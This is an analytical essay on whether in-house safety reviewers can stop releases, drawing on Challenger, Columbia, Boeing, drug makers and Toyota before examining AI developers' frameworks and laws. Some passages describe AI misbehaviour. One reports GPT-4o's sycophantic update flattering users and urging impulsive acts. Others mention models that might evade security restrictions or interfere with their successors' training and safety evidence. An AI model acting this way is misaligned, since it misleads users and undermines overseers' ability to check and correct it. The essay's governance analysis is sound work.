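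The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Lund attributed the reversal to a switch in the burden of proof. He was used to showing NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove this, because Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold would slow the seals, and a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. A nurse doesn't face a comparable burden when a doctor hasn't washed their hands, because the nurse can see the lapse directly.

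Thiokol's limit was also not in the written launch criteria. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that the company was inventing a criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it. This was a reasonable objection to a permanent rule, but in its first call that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. One more delay would have done little harm, but accepting Thiokol's reason for it threatened the whole schedule.

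The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute. Mulloy considered it settled at his level, and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, did not report it to his superiors either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The engineers had no way to reach officials above those managers who might have supported them.

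NASA's safety staff might have helped, but nobody had thought to invite them to the conference. The Rogers Commission found that the head of quality assurance at Marshall reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

### Columbia and the technical authority

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. The office had little control over the safety staff at the space centres, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth with seven people on board. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

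The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes shuttle managers "buying" safety services from the centres, so the programme's budget partly determined how closely anyone checked it. The Gujarat plants that paid their own auditors had much the same arrangement. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

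NASA had told the board investigating the Columbia accident that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not so in practice. During the flight, engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that might have shown it. Safety staff at the meetings were largely silent. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Cost does not explain their refusal, since a photograph would have cost far less than a cancelled launch.

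The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. There was good reason to take that power away from the programme, because 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

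The idea came partly from the US Navy. In its submarine safety programme, begun after the Thresher sank in 1963, managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from both the organisation responsible for it and the one that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme keeps technical decisions similarly separate, and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

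The board's other model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that verifies rockets for the US Air Force and is under no schedule or cost pressure. Launches it verified failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures came from the corporation's own briefing and the two groups of launches may have used different rockets.

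NASA adopted the recommendation and then softened it. At first its chief engineer gave named experts authority over particular systems and technical fields, and paid them from a central pool. On questions of human safety they had equal standing with programme managers, and headquarters settled disputes. In 2006 a new Administrator began moving this authority into NASA's ordinary engineering departments. But programmes still did not fund the authority, and according to NASA (2013) the technical authorities had to approve any waiver of the requirements they owned. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

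The separation between NASA's checkers and its programmes weakened again, although no one abolished it. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that engineering and safety authorities on NASA's new rocket and crew capsule also held programme jobs, which exposed them to cost and schedule pressure. NASA replied that the arrangement was working, but it separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019. It also decided to keep the authorities' independent funding (NASA, 2018).

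In February 2026, NASA published its investigation of the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in 2024. According to WOGX's *Boeing Starliner*, investigators concluded that wider goals, including keeping two companies able to carry astronauts, had influenced engineering decisions before and during the mission. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, also acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track. A formal technical authority had evidently not removed that pressure, although NASA still made the cautious decision to bring the capsule home without its crew after thruster faults during docking.

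### Boeing employees who sign for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new aircraft design itself, so it lets some company employees approve work on its behalf under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's unit had about 1,400 people in 2021. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, they have legal backing, because their signature counts as the regulator's, but Boeing pays them and has aircraft waiting for delivery.

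Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Aviacionaldia (2021) reported that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had approved the software's final design after a change made it significantly more dangerous.

An outside regulator is little help to in-house checkers if its leaders side with the company. The FAA could have corrected Boeing's checkers, but its own experts ran into the same problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes congressional investigators who found that FAA managers had overruled their technical staff "at the behest of Boeing".

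The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included such pressure.

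The FAA then questioned the staff itself. Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 per cent (11 of 32) raised concerns about independence or conflicts of interest. If the FAA chose them at random, the true share among all 1,400 staff could be anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. The low end would be about 280 people, though not everyone who felt pressure will have approved something unsafe. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Boeing told managers to respect the unit's independence and supported a larger survey.

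A Boeing staff survey in 2019 had a response rate of about 60 per cent, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. The usual rate for surveys of this kind is 30 to 40 per cent, so this is a small hint that staff wanted to be heard. Boeing did not release the full results.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more direct control over these employees and created an expert panel to examine the arrangement. Boeing also changed who managed them. In February 2024, the panel reported that this change had "decreased opportunities for interference", as The Air Current noted, but it also found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Employees doubted that the safety programmes would last. At a Senate hearing that April, Senator Maria Cantwell said that interference was still occurring (Office of Senator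 Maria Cantwell, 2024).

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a member of Boeing's certifying unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had already decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. That month the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with government inspectors issuing them in the others. This lets the FAA regularly compare Boeing's work with its own, somewhat like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

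### Rejecting a batch of drugs

Drug companies in the United States must also employ their own checkers, who have unusually direct power. Section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the "authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Under section 211.192, the unit must review and approve the production records before the company releases a batch. The company pays the unit's staff, and section 211.22 does not specify to whom they must report.

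An executive can argue with the unit or replace its head, but she can't lawfully ship a batch that the unit has rejected. Under US law, a drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as adulterated even if the tablets have no defect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories and their records, and it can ask a court to seize the product. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about a food warehouse, the Supreme Court confirmed that a responsible executive can be criminally liable for a violation even if he took no direct part in it. An executive who is eager to ship therefore has a personal reason to accept the unit's decision.

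A rejected batch can be expensive, but the factory can usually make another. The company also has to set its acceptance limits before it makes the batch. If a tablet must contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the stated dose and a sample contains 91, the quality unit can cite a numerical limit set in advance, which Thiokol's engineers could not do.

This system can fail too. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, pleaded guilty to charges that included selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, as part of a $500 million settlement. Inspectors regularly find that quality units have not followed their own written procedures. A quality unit's right to reject a batch does little good if somebody has falsified the test results or the unit doesn't look closely.

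### Toyota's cord

On a traditional Toyota assembly line, any worker who finds a fault or falls behind can pull a cord that runs beside the line. Some plants now have buttons instead. Either one sets off a light and a sound to alert the team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the two of them have fixed the problem by then, the team leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise that section of the line stops.

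This makes it much easier for a junior worker to stop the line. The worker doesn't have to decide alone that a fault justifies halting it, because the pull is first of all a request for help. Most pulls cost very little and are routine, so a supervisor has no reason to take one as an accusation. The cord works without a regulator's backing because Toyota's managers believe that fixing a fault at once costs less than fixing it after workers have built the rest of the car around it.

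Toyota took the cord to a former General Motors factory in Fremont, California, which reopened in 1984 as a joint venture between the two companies. Many of the old workers returned, and quality improved greatly. But Toyota also changed the training, the way teams worked and how managers treated their staff, so, as with the Michigan study, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the right to stop the line.

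The cord also doesn't protect against pressure elsewhere in the business. In December 2023 an outside committee reported that staff at Daihatsu, a car maker owned by Toyota, had cheated on safety tests affecting 64 models. It blamed extremely tight development schedules. Reporting a failed test could have delayed an entire model, whereas a worker who stops the line delays only a few cars.

### What makes a stop hold

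| Case | Who employs the checker | Who can override | What a stop costs | Outside backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The booster's manufacturer | The manufacturer's managers | Hours at first, perhaps months if the limit became a rule | None reached by the engineers |
| NASA's technical authority | NASA, with money from outside the programme | Headquarters | A delayed mission | Congress and its auditors, usually afterwards |
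| Boeing's certifying unit | Boeing | Lawfully only the FAA, though managers can apply pressure | A delayed delivery or a redesign | The FAA, whose managers sided with Boeing on the 737 MAX |
| Drug quality unit | The drug company | Nobody in the company can lawfully ship a rejected batch | Usually one batch | The FDA and the courts |
| Toyota's cord | Toyota | The team leader, after coming to look | Seconds or minutes | None |

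All of these checkers worked for the organisation that wanted the product, so their employer doesn't distinguish the better arrangements from the worse ones. The cost of a stop matters more. Drug companies reject batches and Toyota's workers pull cords as part of normal business, so both the people who call a stop and the people who have to accept it have practice. At NASA and Boeing, a serious stop was rare and expensive. The Navy's submarine programme is a partial exception because, although holding back a submarine is also expensive, the people who verify the work are relatively immune to budget pressure.

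A limit written down in advance makes an override harder to disguise. Thiokol's managers could treat the engineers' objection as one opinion about uncertain data, but a manager who ships a drug after a failed test has to break a rule or falsify a record, and either can leave evidence for an inspector. But written limits are not enough if the decision-maker can waive them quietly. In July 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the booster seals. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know it existed.

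An outside body helps only if it learns about the objection in time and wants to act. Thiokol's engineers needed a direct route to the launch director, and proposals for internal audit at AI developers would similarly let auditors report to the board of directors. Boeing's staff could appeal to a regulator but feared the consequences. The FDA depends less on employees' willingness to complain, because its inspectors can read the batch records themselves.

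An AI release looks more like a shuttle launch than a batch of tablets, because a developer may have only one new model ready and rejecting it could delay the release by months. The developer could still borrow from the drug rules by setting its limits before testing and making sure that anyone who releases a model despite a reviewer's refusal leaves a record that outsiders will see.

### What accident inquiries leave out

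Governments investigate disasters but rarely investigate products that a checker quietly held back. Imagine that engineers object before 100 of 1,000 launches, managers override them 50 times, and one of those 50 flights ends in disaster. Investigators will learn about that override, but probably not about the other 49 or the 50 launches where managers listened. Readers of their report could easily conclude that overrides usually end in disaster, or that managers never listen, and both conclusions would be wrong. These records therefore can't be used to calculate how often in-house checkers fail.

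Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights, and all six returned safely. An engineer who had objected to any of them would have looked too cautious, and nobody would have held hearings about the objection.

Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning can seem clearer to them than it did to the people who ignored it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules and had come to accept a little more seal damage after each successful flight, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. If she is right, commercial pressure explains less of the accident than the commission thought, and a checker who had worked alongside those managers for years might have accepted the damage too.

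The successful cases are biased the other way. The Columbia board chose the Navy's programmes because they had good records, and did not look for organisations with the same structure and worse results. Counts of rejected batches, cord pulls and refused signatures, along with what later happened to the products, would be better evidence than either kind of case. Companies have many of these numbers but rarely publish them.

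## What AI developers' written rules let checkers do

A drug company can't lawfully ship a batch that its own quality unit has rejected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for reviewing models before release, but none gives the employees who test models a similar veto. Staff can measure, report and recommend, but executives or senior committees decide. The rules differ mainly in how easily a decision-maker could ignore bad news without anyone else finding out.

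### The advisory group at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two danger levels for each ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

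The main checker is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. It receives a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. Staff set thresholds for the automated tests beforehand, much as a drug company sets its limits before making a batch. Crossing a threshold only suggests that the model has reached a capability level. The group then makes a "holistic judgment", which can include how far it trusts the tests. It can also ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies by outside experts.

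For a model that has reached High, the group also gets a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each and how well that protection works. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It has committed to keeping its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

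These recommendations all go to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

So the group cannot stop a release the way the Hopkins nurses could stop a procedure. A resident who continued after a nurse said to stop was breaking the unit's rule, but the framework allows the chief executive to release a model against the group's advice.

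OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Terms last one year and are renewable, so leadership could replace a chair who had recommended against two launches when the term ended. The Gujarat plants that chose their own auditors had similar power over them.

The group does decide a few things itself. It approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could come about. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, which matters because a model outside the framework skips the other reviews.

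Only the board of directors can reverse the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee before a launch that leadership has rejected the group's advice. Challenger's launch director similarly had the power to wait for warmer weather, but nobody told him about the engineers' objection.

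Suppose the group found a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway. OpenAI would have a record, because it documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee could ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details. The public would get the company's reasons for the release, but OpenAI has not promised to publish the group's advice.

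An employee who learned of the disagreement could then report a possible violation of the framework, arguing that it forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. Leadership could answer that it decides what is sufficient and has accepted the remaining risk. Both readings fit the text, and the board would have to choose between them.

### Rules that the decision-maker can change

Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until the company had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had no such model then and expected to update the framework before building one.

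In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its cyberattack abilities. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The framework needed revising, since most of it dated from December 2023. But if a company writes a detailed rule only when it is about to apply to a model, the drafters know which model the rule could delay and roughly how much the delay would cost.

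Accounts also conflict on how OpenAI now organises the staff who do the assessments. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team remains.

### Reviews before staff use a model

A review just before public release can come too late if employees have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review each time it moves between stages, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

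During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model in a sealed computer environment and watching what it does. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions. They also replay records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves on ordinary tasks. There are further tests before public release, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

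The Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process. The group has more formal power over whether OpenAI publishes an incident than over whether it releases the model. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". This requirement suits a checklist because anyone can see whether the document exists, though judging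 whether its argument is good requires someone with expertise and some independence.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It was the fifth version in less than five months. The policy works differently from OpenAI's because Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements.

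Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of the company's own plans and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but these are "not hard commitments". Every few months it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

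The change makes a checker's work harder. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or what protections the model will then need. That is probably an honest description of the science. Anthropic asks for a strong argument instead. A checker can compare a score with a set threshold in a minute, but needs knowledge, time and courage to disagree with a long argument by senior colleagues.

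The policy's central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out. Version 2.2, of May 2025, set out the role in some detail, and version 3.4 describes its governance commitments as similar to those of the previous policy. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included approving training and release decisions. The officer and the chief executive together judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it from staff or outsiders to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

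As written, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement in two ways. The officer had to approve a release, whereas OpenAI's group only advises on one. The directors also received the feedback, including any objections, before the release. Version 2.2 did not specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed, but requiring the officer's approval seems to imply that the officer could refuse it.

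In October 2024, however, Anthropic gave the officer's role to an insider, Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. A founder can stand up to a chief executive in a way that a junior tester can't. But Kaplan also helped to build the company and its models, so he is exposed to motivated judgement in much the same way as the chief executive.

Version 2.2 let junior staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, and required a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also barred Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an update to its noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Like Toyota's cord, the informal route is a good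 idea because it lets an employee who isn't sure ask for help before she accuses anyone.

Employees can use these channels to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic would breach it by failing to publish a Risk Report when one was due, but not merely by publishing one that an employee thinks is too optimistic. Version 3.4 leaves more open to argument than the older versions did, and the right to report violations protects employees less when the policy contains fewer requirements that anyone can clearly violate.

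Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers a review done before staff begin using a new model. The review appears in the chapter on models that might act against the company's wishes. According to the scaling policy, that danger is greatest inside AI companies, because a model that employees use heavily could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The report also includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. Claude may well spot errors that people miss, but as Anthropic's own model it is no more independent of the company than the staff are.

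Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. This lets executives pause development, but it gives reviewers no rule they can cite to require a pause.

In one item on the industry list, Anthropic recommends controls to prevent employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on using AI that can automate research. It makes no similar recommendation there about the decision to release a model.

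### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, staff build safeguards and write a safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body has found the case adequate. This comes close to giving the body authority to stop a release. DeepMind's text has no exception like OpenAI's, which lets leaders proceed after a negative recommendation.

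DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about who holds this power. The February 2025 version gave three examples of suitable bodies, joined by "and/or": DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework doesn't specify who sits on them, whether one member can block a release, or whether a Google executive can overrule them. It also names no individual who can halt a launch, so an employee with serious doubts the day before a release couldn't use it to find out whom to call.

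| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer, with feedback from other staff | One or more company councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | The governance body the company considers appropriate |
| Who can override a refusal | Chief executive, since the group only advises | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
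| Who hears about it | Board committee; staff on request; the public in summary | Board and Trust before release (version 2.2); the public through Risk Reports | Governments, in some serious cases |

### Why executives keep the last word

OpenAI's remark about filibustering raises a fair concern that a committee could block a release by never reaching a conclusion. A deadline would deal with this. If the committee had two weeks to object, silence after that could count as consent, and an objection could still be binding.

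Both companies also cite competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument could be right, and a policy that ignored competitors might do harm. But almost any developer could make this argument at almost any time, since a rival is nearly always about to ship. It also depends on an executive's belief that the world is better off with her company in front, which is a very tempting belief for an executive. And it addresses how strict the rules should be, but not who should apply them. A reviewer with binding power could also take competitors into account. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, because it thinks that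 ideally third parties would judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

OpenAI's framework deals with competition more narrowly. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Leaders therefore have to announce that they are lowering safeguards because of a rival, but not that they are going ahead against the advisory group's advice. The framework could easily require an announcement in both cases.

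A more general argument for executive control is that somebody has to weigh the good a model may do against the harm. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products will tend to refuse approval too often. The US Navy's submarine programme faces the same trade-off and still gives its verifiers a veto.

### Scores from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2026 edition, it asked OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would let the group stop a release rather than only recommend against it.

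By itself, the change might achieve less than expected. Leadership would still appoint the group and could still replace its chair each year. Members who knew that a "no" was final might also become more reluctant to give one, since each refusal would delay the company by weeks and have their names on it. Longer terms, and a rule that only the board could remove a member, would protect the change. If OpenAI wouldn't go that far, it could at least send every rejected recommendation to the board committee before the release.

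*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. When the study first appeared, in December 2025, the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall came from omitting practices that other AI developers had already written down.

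Scores like these rate only what a company has written down. A company could write a good framework and ignore it, as the English hospitals ignored checklists they already had, or it could behave better than its rules require. The scores are still useful for assessing decision rights, because a right that exists only by custom can disappear when the chief executive changes.

### Auditors who report to the board

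Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed borrowing a structure from banks and other large companies. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Researchers and product managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance specialists form the second, which advises and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

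OpenAI's advisory group is roughly a second line. It reviews a particular model and reports to the executive who wants to release it. An internal auditor would review the process and report to someone above that executive. She might take the last ten releases and check whether the group had seen the full test results each time, whether the version it reviewed was the one customers got, and how often leadership had rejected its advice. She could answer most of these questions from records, so she wouldn't need to be a better judge of biological weapons than the testers.

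In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that an audit team could find practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk than they get from management. The team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Under normal auditing standards, the board rather than the chief executive approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. This rule directly addresses the weakness in OpenAI's one-year appointments.

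Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It adds friction, which people at a company racing its competitors will resent. Senior managers can capture the audit team, for instance by controlling its members' access to information or their careers. Auditors must also recognise bad practice in a field where good practice is still unsettled. There is little evidence that the three-line model works, even in finance, where banks with all three lines have had many scandals. Schuett calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient, which seems about right.

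An audit would also do little on the night of a launch, because auditors usually work on a schedule and examine what has already happened. An audit could have told NASA's leadership that managers kept waiving the constraint on the booster seals, but it would probably not have stopped the launch the next morning. A tester who finds a problem two days before a model's release needs someone to call, as the Hopkins nurses had.

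### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of public rules now affect these arrangements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places the most duties on developers that train the very largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides on a release or on extensive internal use, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the rules. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

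SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide what to put in it. If the framework gives the chief executive the final decision, the chief executive can overrule every safety reviewer and still comply with it.

The largest developers have also separated the promises that count for SB 53 from their better-known voluntary policies, so a breach of those policies does not automatically break the law. OpenAI's official framework under the law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter document that refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company makes release decisions. The shorter document is broader in some ways. It applies to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also bars release of a model whose remaining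 risk is above an acceptable level, but it describes the advisory group mainly as a source of recommendations. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

SB 53 is more helpful to individual employees. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses.

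The law gives checkers real backing from outside the company, but it has gaps. It protects testers and perhaps not product engineers, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A quarterly briefing may also come two months after the release. And the law protects checkers who speak up, but the company can still release the model.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives more detail on how a company should divide responsibility for risk. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter lists four responsibilities for each company to assign: overseeing the most serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how staff manage them, and giving assurance that the process works. The executive who handles support and monitoring may not also run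 the research or product development that creates the risk, so a company's chief scientist could not hold that post.

The assurance role is close to the one Schuett proposed. Someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit team or its equivalent, has to report on the company's risk management to the board or another suitably independent body. Under the Code, companies should also not retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities, and should remind staff of the whistleblower policy every year. Like SB 53, the Code does not give any employee the right to halt a release.

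OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of its arrangements under the Code. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, and major changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee. The summary mentions no internal audit team, but the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may mention one.

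## What happened when staff or reviewers found a problem at AI developers

The written rules leave release decisions to executives and senior committees, but they can't show how those people respond to bad news. A few cases since 2022 give some idea. Companies have released models despite warnings from testers or a partner company. They have also held models back, though those orders seem to have come from company leaders rather than from anyone whose job was to check.

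### Testers with a vague worry about GPT-4o

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users far more than before, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The cause was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the update before the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company set their warning aside.

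OpenAI had several kinds of check. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

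OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch. Its account does not identify who made the decision.

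OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI now says launching was "the wrong call".

The testers could report that something seemed wrong, but they couldn't delay the launch. Like the hospital worker watching the chest drain, they had no agreed standard to point to. The downside of a delay doesn't explain the decision to launch very well, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o and OpenAI would have lost little by waiting a week.

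The A/B test that outweighed the testers' judgment was also a poor way to find out whether they were right. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one change in the update was a new training signal based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if it has become worse in other ways.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes give testers' impressions more weight, but they don't give a tester the right to stop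 a launch, which still depends on somebody at OpenAI deciding that the concerns are serious enough.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, expected to have little time to examine the original GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. A company representative quoted by the Sun Journal said that he and OpenAI's leaders agreed in April to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

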